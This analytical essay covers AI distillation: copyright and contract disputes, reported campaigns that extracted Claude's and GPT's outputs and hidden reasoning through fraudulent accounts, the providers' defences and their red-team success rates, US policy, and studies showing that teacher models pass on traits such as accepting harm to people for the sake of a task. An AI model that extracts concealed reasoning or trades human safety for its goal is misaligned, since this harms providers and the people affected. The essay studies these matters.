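Laboratories train on books and websites without asking permission, then forbid their customers to train on their models' outputs. The US government supports the laboratories' unlicensed training. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement in the copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers have brought against OpenAI. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, reports that the department called OpenAI's training "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use, the exception that permits some copying without a licence. The department also argued that having to license everything would make training impossible and give foreign adversaries an advantage. Klaassen objects that the same government condemns Chinese companies for training on American models' outputs. Henderson and Lemley make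 a similar charge against the laboratories, saying they would deny competitors the fair-use argument they rely on themselves.

The best reply is that fair use is a defence to a copyright claim, while the laboratories' complaint is about breach of contract. A novelist whose book ends up in a training set usually had no agreement with OpenAI, but the health team bought a service at an agreed price and accepted the ban as part of the deal. OpenAI can consistently hold that copyright law lets anyone learn from published text and that customers should keep their agreements. It can add that a student model trained to answer like GPT might replace GPT, whereas a chatbot seldom replaces a novel.

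Providers also argue that unpaid copying undermines investment. Beck Reed Riden compares a reported development cost of more than $2 billion for ChatGPT-5 with about $6 million for DeepSeek's R1, which OpenAI alleges was partly distilled from ChatGPT. If copying were always that cheap, fewer people would pay to build the original. But the comparison exaggerates the gap, because the $6 million covers only the marginal computing cost of training. US copyright also doesn't reward effort alone. The Supreme Court denied protection to a telephone directory in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) because it wasn't original enough.

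The reply about promises answers the charge of contradiction only if the laboratories keep their own agreements. Many websites have terms too, and Reddit has sued Anthropic in a case that DRI discusses. If a court enforced OpenAI's terms against the health team, websites could more easily enforce "do not train" clauses against OpenAI. Henderson and Lemley suggest that this risk helps explain why laboratories haven't sued to enforce their terms. A general reluctance to sue doesn't explain it. Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* reports that a judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI in June 2026 and that Apple filed its own in July.

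### What the ROSS ruling decides

Four weeks after the Justice Department's statement, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS. The start-up had used Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, to train its own legal research tool. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright. She found that ROSS's use wasn't fair because the start-up aspired to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

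She called it "an ordinary copyright case". The court also stressed that it was not ruling on generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested in generative AI cases soon. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from the advocacy group Authors Alliance, argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways.

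Human editors wrote the headnotes, whereas distillation trains on a machine's answers. The court did not have to decide whether anyone can own such answers or whether a contract can stop people from training on them. If a later court found copyright in GPT's answers, ROSS would make fair use a poor defence for a student model that competes with its teacher. For now, the decision is more of a threat to the laboratories, since publishers can argue that chatbots compete with them. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the Justice Department's position, which concerned OpenAI's general-purpose models. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Thomson Reuters told the court the department's statement gave ROSS no support.

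### Why doubt is enough to deter a small developer

The health team would have a good chance of defeating most of these claims, but it would have to pay a lawyer. Henderson and Lemley expect some users to obey unenforceable terms just to avoid a long lawsuit. They report that AI companies have threatened to enforce their terms, and that some have accused researchers of distillation after disliking the researchers' published results. They also cite research showing that people feel obliged to keep agreements that a court wouldn't enforce.

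The possible savings are too small to justify much risk. The team's answers would cost $2,000 from Claude Fable 5 and much less from an open-weight model. Suppose that defending even the early stages of a lawsuit cost $200,000. A 1% chance of being sued would then add $2,000 to the expected cost of using Claude, doubling it. The team might also have to guarantee to a hospital or an investor that it had the right to use its training data, and believing that it would probably win a lawsuit is a weak basis for that guarantee.

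The ROSS case shows how long the uncertainty can last. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020. In September 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas decided a jury should settle the main questions, and in February 2025 he reversed himself on nearly all of them. The appeal took until September 2026. ROSS had shut down in early 2021, saying the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money, so a win would have come years too late to save it.

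## Hidden reasoning, account bans and government action

OpenAI and Anthropic can stop customers from copying their models by hiding the most useful parts of the output, refusing suspicious requests and closing accounts, none of which requires winning in court. Both companies did more of all three in 2026, after reporting large copying campaigns by Chinese competitors.

### The reported campaigns

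In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the three companies used resellers that ran large networks of accounts, replaced any that Anthropic closed, and mixed the companies' requests with those of ordinary customers.

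| Company | Exchanges | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and tool use |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, programming, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship |

Anthropic based these attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies, but it didn't publish the records. None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

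OpenAI described a smaller campaign in September. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), it began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when about 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests designed to extract the model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI didn't disclose how many of the requests worked. It attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but, CyberScoop notes, gave no technical evidence.

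The US government endorsed the general accusation the same month, in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies listed Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies that Anthropic had named. They wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

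Some details of the advisory are hard to believe. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the period is wrong. They also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although its licence lets anyone train on its answers. Neither point refutes the main accusation, but a list that mixes permitted and forbidden sources is a poor guide for a small developer trying to stay within the rules.

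### What the providers hide

Closed services withhold most token probabilities and also hide the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI shows customers a summary. Anthropic sends the reasoning encrypted, and the customer's software returns it with the next message so that Claude can continue from it.

Copiers found ways to manipulate conversations to make a model print its hidden reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by tying the reasoning to the exact conversation that produced it. If a customer changes an earlier message, OpenAI's newest models discard the reasoning that came after it. Anthropic returns an error unless the customer chooses to continue without the reasoning (*Preserved thinking*).

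The companies also screen individual requests. OpenAI trains its models to refuse to reveal their reasoning while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. Separate classifiers check inputs and outputs, including text that a model passes to outside tools.

### What a student learns from exact reasoning

OpenAI tested how effective this secrecy is. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes the experiment. A teacher model of roughly GPT-6 Astra's ability worked through programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of the same student model, one on the summaries that customers can see and the other on the full reasoning, and gave both a small amount of reinforcement learning. The table shows their scores on two cybersecurity tests with the largest thinking limit, about 520,000 tokens.

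| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning limits the transfer of dangerous skills, even when the original tasks were harmless. The results support this, with two qualifications. When limited to about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, compared with 13.6% for the student trained on full reasoning. Perhaps the latter had learned to reason at greater length than the limit allowed. Hiding the reasoning also seems to make copying harder without preventing it, since the summary student with reinforcement learning beat the full-reasoning student without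 it on both tests.

Anthropic found a similar gap in programming. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

Hidden reasoning also matters to developers who want to copy a model's caution, because a closed service would not supply the kind of text that the EASE students learned from. Hiding a teacher's reasoning to keep others from copying its hacking skills also hides how it decides whether to answer a question about an overdose with a refusal, a dose limit or advice to call an ambulance. The health team loses little as long as good open-weight teachers remain available.

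### How well the defences work

OpenAI measured its progress by having six AI models act as attackers. They could change tactics as they went, but they saw only what an outside customer would see. Attempts to extract the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original defences and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

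The model and its defences changed together, so the test can't separate their effects. Even with a low success rate, successes can add up over a large campaign. If these averages applied to single requests, the 16,000 requests sent on the two busiest days in July would have produced about 8,600 successes at the old rate and 32 at the new one. A few dozen examples would be of little use to a large laboratory, and OpenAI would hope to close the accounts before the number grew.

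In October Anthropic wrote that early evidence suggested its new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by 90 to 99 percent, a figure that comes from real traffic. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as counting "reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". The figure therefore doesn't cover the ordinary answers that the health team would collect. It presumably also omits any extraction Anthropic failed to notice.

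These defences cost the companies money. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up "meaningful" revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Copiers are good customers, as Anthropic admits, so a provider has some incentive to leave them alone. If only one provider acts, copiers can move to another.

### How a small developer looks to a detector

OpenAI now takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that number rose sharply over the summer. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts in total, some less than two hours after an attack began.

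Anthropic looks for a large volume of requests in a few areas, repetitive prompts and content that would be valuable for training. The health team's plan to send 50,000 health questions in a standard format has all three features. The fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged about 670 exchanges each, so the team would send roughly 75 times as many from one account. DeepSeek's whole reported campaign was only about three times as large as the team's plan. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, as the team would do to collect AI feedback.

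Closing the team's account might be correct under the rules, since both companies restrict training on their models' answers. A team that asks GPT to label 20,000 invented patient messages for an internal classifier is a harder case, because OpenAI's exception may allow it but its traffic would look much the same as the first team's. NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and a small team with one batch of data to label would do that.

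OpenAI also tightened its usage policy on 20 November. According to 日本時事新聞, the revised policy forbids customers to use OpenAI's models or their output to create training data, write tasks, or grade, rank or select data for a model meant to replace OpenAI's. The ban applies even if the customer does this for somebody else and trains nothing itself. This removes most of the doubt about whether grading counts as development, and makes it riskier for the team to collect answers for a university group. It is still unclear whether a local health assistant counts as a replacement for an OpenAI model.

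Anthropic puts the false-alarm rate of its reasoning classifiers below 0.1%. If the errors were random, they would block fewer than 50 of the team's 50,000 requests. They probably aren't, because a request for a careful explanation looks more like extraction than a request for a recipe does. Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since 24 September, but at a few cents each the team would hardly notice. OpenAI's paper gives no equivalent rate. An error rate for closed accounts would be more useful to a small developer than one for blocked requests, since one mistaken closure could halt a project.

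Documented cases of legitimate customers losing access are rare. Interconnects noted in spring 2026 that only one prominent case of a provider restricting corporate accounts for distillation preceded the actions against Chinese companies. This is mildly reassuring, but the observation predates the summer's increase in closures, and nobody would report on a six-person team that lost its account.

### Costs for customers who follow the rules

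New and small customers face some of the extra checks first. In February Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because copiers had most often exploited those routes. On several models, its restrictions on editing conversations apply only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, though on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 they apply to everyone.

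The restrictions mostly affect developers of agents, who often shorten a long conversation by replacing old messages with a summary. OpenAI's newest models then lose their later reasoning and have to redo it, which takes longer, costs more and can produce worse answers. Both companies offer tools for shortening conversations without this loss. The health team would have little to change, because it collects single answers and its patients talk to Apertus.

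Hidden reasoning also makes a closed model harder to supervise. In the blog post *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, software architect O'Shei (2026) objects that customers pay for this reasoning and need it to notice when an agent is going wrong. O'Shei accepts that the reasoning isn't always reliable but thinks it is often the earliest warning. OpenAI was already showing summaries instead of the full text, so the new measures mainly close leaks. Still, a developer who needs to inspect a model's reasoning has a good reason to choose an open-weight model.

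The agencies' advisory also recommends that providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers to make the answers less useful as training data. This is more worrying for a health project than a blocked request, which the team would at least notice. If a provider wrongly suspected the project, the health team might receive slightly worse medical answers without knowing it, and train its assistant on them. A clinician's review of 1,000 answers would probably miss a fault that affected only a few of the other 49,000.

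It is also uncertain how well altered answers would stop a determined copier. *The Distillation Game* tested such defences on mathematics problems. Student models that adapted to a defence recovered substantially more of the teacher's ability than ordinary tests had suggested. A provider that wants to protect honest customers would do better to refuse a suspicious request openly and let the customer appeal.

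### US measures at the end of 2026

The advisory does not legally bind customers, and the agencies call distillation itself "a legitimate and useful technique". *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) says the White House had issued a memorandum in April. Interconnects mentioned an executive order pushing for action, which may be the April memorandum, and a bill that had moved out of a congressional committee.

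Proposals in Congress include H.R. 8283, a House bill against the theft of American AI models, and an October bill on guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency. In November OpenAI endorsed tighter export controls on chips and legislation that would let the government identify and sanction foreign groups that extract models' capabilities. So the government probably did not yet have a dedicated power to impose sanctions for distillation.

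Whether such measures would affect the health team depends largely on how they define the offence. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as the "systematic and unauthorized use" of a model's outputs or reasoning to help train another model. The team's 50,000 answers would fit that definition if the team had no permission. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, uses a much narrower definition, which requires extraction at scale, unauthorised access to American systems, and the aim of building models for a foreign adversary or for entities tied to one. That definition would not cover a health team outside adversary countries, even if the team had broken its contract.

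Exempting "authorised" distillation would not settle every case. CNAS gives Olmo 3 as an example of legitimate distillation, yet some of that model's training answers came from GPT-4.1, and OpenAI's standard terms restrict such use. In Interconnects, Lambert considers a developer who uses GPT to make training data for a small tool that extracts text from PDFs, uses the tool to prepare a large dataset, and trains a new model on it. It isn't obvious whether the new model has been distilled from GPT. A law that covered every such chain would apply to much of academic AI research.

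### Who would bear the cost of broad rules

Lambert argues that the real offence is abuse of a service, through jailbreaks, hacking or false identities, and that "distillation attack" is a harmful name for it. He fears that lawmakers will associate distillation, an ordinary research technique, with crime. He thinks Chinese companies would probably carry on regardless, while American developers would obey even vague rules because they can't take the legal risk. He doesn't expect Congress to ban open models outright, but he worries about paperwork and uncertain liability, especially for anyone building on a Chinese model whose developer had distilled an American one. Western academics and small companies would then lose the models they depend on most.

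Supporters of tougher measures can answer that they are targeting campaigns like those Anthropic described, which relied on thousands of fraudulent accounts that no honest university group needs. OpenAI's experiment also gives them a security argument that is stronger than a complaint about lost sales. In it, a student model that learned from defensive work improved its offensive skills. Anthropic adds that copying undermines export controls on chips, and that observers wrongly take the resulting Chinese models as proof that the controls have failed.

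Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Lambert worked on Olmo, which learned from other companies' models, and the laboratories would like fewer competitors. Their positions are compatible as long as a law punishes fraudulent access and does not restrict later use of published models. They conflict if the government also penalises people who use what the accused companies released. The six companies in the advisory include the makers of DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen. Most new derivative models build on Qwen. Sanctions that made it legally risky would hurt thousands of developers who never deceived anyone, and could do little about copies already downloaded.

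Sokhansanj advises finding out how much distillation contributes to the threat before locking in new restrictions. That seems right for penalties on downstream users, where the harm to small developers is fairly predictable and the security benefit is not. The same advice is a weaker reason to delay action against fake accounts. Lambert also reports the investor Kevin Xu's suggestion that copying may help the American laboratories, because competitors who rely on it never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. This is speculative and would be an odd reason for a company to leave its service open.

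Licensed access could spare small developers much of this trouble, but what the laboratories offer doesn't quite fit their needs. CNAS notes that OpenAI provides distillation tools that let business customers create custom versions of its models, but the health team couldn't use the results to train Apertus. Anthropic can authorise outside training case by case. A standard permission for safety examples alone, covering refusals, emergency advice and the reasoning behind them, would give the team what it most wants to copy while revealing little about programming or hacking.

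## Whose values spread through shared teachers

Suppose a man asks the health team's assistant whether to tell his mother that her cancer is terminal. The assistant replies that she has a right to know and should make her own decisions about treatment. Many families in the region would expect relatives to make such decisions together, and nobody on the team chose the assistant's answer.

The norm of putting the individual's choice first may have started as a sentence in a laboratory's written principles. The laboratory trained its model on those principles, the team collected 50,000 of the model's answers, and the student model learned the norm from them. Using the laboratory's model as a judge could have had the same effect, because it would have ranked answers about the mother's rights above answers about the family. The laboratory would then have normative influence, the power to shape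 what other people's models treat as right, harmful or acceptable to say. It can have this influence without wanting it or knowing that the team exists.

### What the laboratories publish

Anthropic calls its constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and says the text directly shapes Claude's behaviour. People inside and outside the company and several Claude models helped write it, so earlier models had some part in describing how later ones should behave.

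OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority:

- **Root:** nobody can override these rules, which mostly prohibit things, such as helping to build weapons of mass destruction.
- **System:** only OpenAI can set or change these.
- **Developer:** the company building an application can change these defaults.
- **User:** users and developers can change these defaults, but only explicitly.
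- **Guideline:** context alone can change these. A user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces them. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves", which is close to what the assistant told the son. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms. Those norms differ between places, and a student model copies whichever ones its teacher applied.

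Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the spec and found the chain of command basically unchanged. But OpenAI had removed sections asking the model to love humanity and be curious, and had moved a rule about controlling side effects from root to user level. He objects to treating love of humanity as a matter of style. He also thinks the revision widened the contrast with Anthropic, whose constitution emphasises character and virtue, while OpenAI's document mostly sets out rules of action. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September.

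OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that training a model to choose which instructions to obey, based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI prefers to let developers and users change most of the defaults. This works for its customers, but much less well for people who use a model trained on GPT's answers.

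### Borrowing the text and inheriting the conduct

Anthropic released its constitution under CC0, a public-domain dedication, and OpenAI did the same with the October 2025 Model Spec. The health team could copy either document, delete what doesn't suit its region and add a passage on how families share bad news. The team would know which norms it had adopted and could argue about them with local doctors, but it would still have to train its model to follow them.

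If the team trains on the teacher's answers instead, it gets the teacher's behavior without the reasons for it. It also loses the levels of authority among the teacher's rules. A developer using GPT can switch off many defaults with one line in the prompt, but an answer looks the same whether it came from a root rule or a guideline, so the student may learn a weak default as a fixed habit. The team can avoid some of this by putting its own norms in the prompt when it collects the answers, at least on the questions those norms cover.

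The student also learns the teacher's actual behavior, which isn't always what the laboratory intended. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. When the laboratory revises its principles, the student keeps the old behavior until someone retrains it. It's a little odd that both companies give away their principles but restrict training on their models' answers, which are easier to use and spread the companies' values further.

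### Opinions that pass through unrelated work

Two studies from October 2026 suggest that collecting only technical answers from a teacher model is often not enough to keep the teacher's opinions out of a developer's own model.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, started with American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree. They had 200 questions that divide Democrats from Republicans, 156 that divide people by education and 104 that divide them by religion. For each pair of groups they built eleven training sets, in which the share of answers matching the first group's view rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on these sets and measured each model's leaning:

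```
agreement with group 1 = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)
```

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model's answer matches the majority of group 1 and group 2. A score of 0.5 means no leaning. On rephrased training questions, the models exaggerated any imbalance in the data. For instance, if 70% of the examples matched Democratic opinion, the score was above 0.7. Having the model reason before answering mostly removed the exaggeration, but the model still learned the leaning. On questions outside the training data, the models also leaned towards the group that had supplied more of the answers, but less strongly.

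The researchers then used Llama models with such leanings as teachers for small students from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families. The leanings transferred even though the distillation data contained ordinary tasks and no explicit opinion questions. The teachers were artificial, trained on little except survey answers, so a commercial assistant's milder opinions might transfer less.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested a moral tendency rather than a political one. They trained two versions of Qwen3 32B on 22 short scenarios that ended in a decision. One version learned to accept a risk of harm to people for the sake of its task, and the other learned to avoid it. On ManagerBench, a test in which a model running an operation must choose between its goal and human safety, the first version avoided harm 24.9% of the time, the second 56.3%, and the original model 50.6%. All three did about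 equally well on science questions and refused about as many harmful requests, so ordinary quality and safety checks would probably have missed the difference.

Both versions then answered science and engineering questions from a pool of about 16,000. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version could answer correctly and trained students on the correct answers. The table shows how often two of the students avoided harm on ManagerBench.

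| Student and training | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, full answers | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 |
| Granite 4.1 8B, full answers | 28.0% | 51.5% | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, without telltale tokens | 31.7% | 51.3% | 19.6 |
| Granite 4.1 8B, without telltale tokens | 36.8% | 46.3% | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, teacher only scores | 28.4% | 35.8% | 7.4 |
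| Granite 4.1 8B, teacher only scores | 33.4% | 42.5% | 9.1 |

The telltale tokens are those at the roughly 2% of positions where the two teachers would have written different words. Most are ordinary words, such as "spread" or "rather". Leaving them out of the loss removed part of the gap, while leaving out the same number of random positions did not. Having another model rewrite the answers didn't eliminate the effect, and sometimes added one of the rewriter's own tendencies. The last two rows used on-policy distillation.

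The Granite result is more troubling for small developers because Granite is IBM's model and shares no origin with Qwen. Research on subliminal learning had suggested that hidden traits pass mainly between models with the same starting weights, even when the teacher's text contradicts the trait, as in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026). Worked answers to science problems apparently pass on more of a teacher's traits between unrelated models than lists of numbers do. The health team therefore runs a larger risk with an unrelated teacher than those earlier experiments implied.

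The effect was weaker in students of a Mistral teacher, and the three Granite students in that group barely differed. Tests of refusals showed no consistent pattern. Tang and Yen had also deliberately modified their teachers to differ, though ordinary models differ too. The unmodified Mistral model avoided harm only 36.8% of the time, much less often than the unmodified Qwen3 32B.

### Political censorship in Chinese models

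Chinese developers train their public models, including the widely copied Qwen and DeepSeek R1, to avoid questions about topics like the Tiananmen Square massacre and Taiwan, or to answer them with the government's position. Whether that training affects other developers' products probably depends on what those developers borrow.

A developer who fine-tunes the weights starts with the censorship in place. To remove it from R1, the search company Perplexity had experts list about 300 censored subjects, collected 40,000 prompts about them in several languages and retrained the model on factual answers. It reported that the resulting February 2025 version, R1 1776, answered such questions and kept R1's mathematics and reasoning scores. A determined developer can therefore remove much of the censorship, but a team that fine-tunes Qwen on clinic conversations has no reason to collect 40,000 political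 prompts, so its assistant would presumably keep most of Qwen's censorship.

Training on answers gives the developer more control, because the developer can filter them first, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3. A set of medical answers from R1 would contain few political refusals even before filtering. The results on unrelated tasks are a reason not to rely entirely on filters, but those studies did not test censorship. Censorship is tied to particular subjects and may not spread the way a general attitude to risk does.

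Evidence on ordinary derivatives is limited, but a developer can check its own model cheaply. The health team could ask its base model and its finished student the same 100 political questions in English, Chinese and the regional language, and compare the answers. Some questions should bear on health, such as the origin of Covid-19 or Taiwan's place in the World Health Organization.

American models have their own norms, which their developers' customers may notice less. One of Schlag's reasons for building a Swiss model is that existing ones are "aligned to foreign interests", and he lists both American and Chinese companies as the few private actors who hold the power.

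### Similar answers and their causes

If many models learn from the same teachers, their answers should become more alike. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for this using 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as for a motto or a product description. They collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 models. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. A score of 1 means they are identical, and answers to different requests typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

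Answers to the same request from two different models had similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and they used several identical phrases to describe the same iPhone case. Answers from a single model were at least as similar to each other, averaging above 0.8 for 79% of the requests.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to different requests are the wrong comparison, since any two descriptions of an iPhone case will resemble each other. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8 even when the answers expressed really different ideas. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains unexplained. Neither study had human answers for comparison.

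They also re-examined the original study's best-known example, in which metaphors about time appeared to fall into two groups, rivers and weavers. In their own sample of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river and the rest used dozens of other images. That is still very concentrated, but time was among the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. Models do seem to repeat each other, but less than the original figures suggest. These results don't measure moral agreement, since models that all compare time to a river could still disagree about telling a patient the truth.

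Such a survey also can't show whether models agree because they had the same teachers or because they were trained on the same web text. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data pipelines or contamination by synthetic text may be responsible, but call the causes unclear. The two explanations are also getting harder to separate, because the web now contains a lot of text that GPT and its rivals wrote. A base model can learn from a popular teacher's text on the web even if nobody distills that teacher on purpose.

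An experiment can separate the teacher's influence from that of the student's earlier training by giving several base models the same questions and changing only the teacher. Tang and Yen's figures allow a rough comparison. Qwen and Granite students with the same teacher differed by 3 to 7 points in how often they avoided harm, while changing the teacher for the same base model made a difference of 23 to 28 points. The teacher had far more effect on this one tendency than the students' earlier training, although Tang and Yen had deliberately made the teachers different. The same test with unmodified models from several laboratories as teachers would be better evidence of normative influence than another count of similar slogans.

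### A hundred products with the same fault

Shared teachers don't change how many products have a fault on average, but they change how the faults are distributed. Suppose there are 100 health assistants, each with a 5% chance of some particular fault, such as playing down chest pain in women. If N is the number of products and p the chance of the fault in each:

```
expected number of faulty products = N p
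variance = N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) ρ]
```

Here ρ is the correlation between faults in any two products. It is 0 if the faults are independent and 1 if the two products always have the fault together. Each product contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs adds ρ times as much. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far the number of faulty products typically is from the average of five.

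| Correlation ρ | Expected faulty products | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 15.5 |
| 1 (one teacher, copied perfectly) | 5 | 21.8 |

If faults are independent, a few products will almost always be faulty, and the chance of 20 or more is below one in a million. If all 100 products perfectly copy one teacher, there is a 95% chance that none has the fault and a 5% chance that all do.

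Using a few teachers instead of one reduces the standard deviation less than one might hope. If each product copies one of several independent teachers perfectly, the standard deviation is 21.8 divided by the square root of the effective number of teachers. Two equal teachers give 15.4, and reducing it to 5 would take about 19. Imperfect copying lowers ρ in practice, but teachers also learn from each other, which raises it.

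Whether this matters depends on the harm. If the only harm is that each faulty assistant misleads its own patients, the expected number of misled patients is the same in every row. Shared faults are worse when people rely on variety. A mother who doubts one assistant's advice might ask a second, but if both are students of the same teacher, they could give her the same wrong answer. A shared norm can do similar damage even if it isn't a fault. If every assistant in a country treats a dying patient's diagnosis as a matter for the patient alone, families who disagree may come to seem simply mistaken.

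On the other hand, people are more likely to find a shared fault. If each of 100 developers has a 10% chance of noticing it, at least one almost certainly will, and can warn the others. This advantage shrinks if they all use the same guard model as the judge in their tests.

### The case for a common standard

A good teacher can also lower p. Many small developers have no safety staff, and experiments with EASE showed that even very small students can learn caution from a teacher. Suppose that copying one well-tested model reduces each product's chance of the fault from 5% to 2%. Among 100 products, the expected number of faulty assistants falls from five to two, so anyone who cares only about reducing the number of misled patients should prefer the shared teacher.

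Somebody who mainly fears that every product will fail at once could reasonably disagree. If the harm grows with the square of the number of faulty products, the average of that square for 100 products is about 30 when each has an independent 5% chance of being faulty, and 200 when a shared teacher has a 2% chance of making them all faulty. The teacher would have to cut that chance below about 0.3% to do less harm on average. Squaring is an arbitrary choice, but the example shows that the two sides disagree about how much worse it is for 100 products to fail together than separately.

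This suggests sharing teachers for some behaviours and not others. Hardly anyone wants assistants to differ in whether they recognise a heart attack or refuse to help with a poisoning, so a shared teacher for those behaviours mostly does good, as long as people test it hard. Having assistants all give the same answer on what a son should tell his mother is much less useful.

### Writing and enforcing local principles

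Developers can write their own principles for the contested questions, as the Apertus project did with its charter. Schlag's slides describe the charter as the developers' current view of how models ought to behave, and state that "whoever trains the model decides its values and refusals". However, the outside models that judged Apertus's answers had to interpret the charter. Using several judges probably dilutes any single company's views, but not assumptions the judges all share. The talk includes no measurement of how closely Apertus follows the charter.

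Experiments on removing a political leaning suggest that the success of such steering depends heavily on the method. Liu and colleagues retrained Llama models whose political leanings ranged from one extreme to the other. Fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set of answers brought them all back to the middle. DPO on a balanced set left them close to where they had started, and the most extreme models needed a clear majority of opposing examples. Some training paths that included reinforcement learning never reached the middle, whatever the mixture of examples. Changing the instructions at run time is even less effective for a model with a settled leaning. One such intervention changed 58% of the answers from models that had been neutral throughout a two-stage training, but only 2% from models that had leaned Republican throughout.

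Tang and Yen found something different for attitudes to harm. Preference training after distillation made students more careful, though the student of the harm-accepting teacher still ended up less careful than the student of the unmodified one. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data made them less careful on ManagerBench. So no recipe is generally safe yet, and a team that writes its own principles has to check the finished model on the questions it cares about.

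A developer who wants a model to reflect local values also needs to know what local people think, and AI judges are a poor substitute for asking them. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements of answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people rating each example. Scores from language models and reward models matched the human ratings less well where people disagreed, which is where values matter most.

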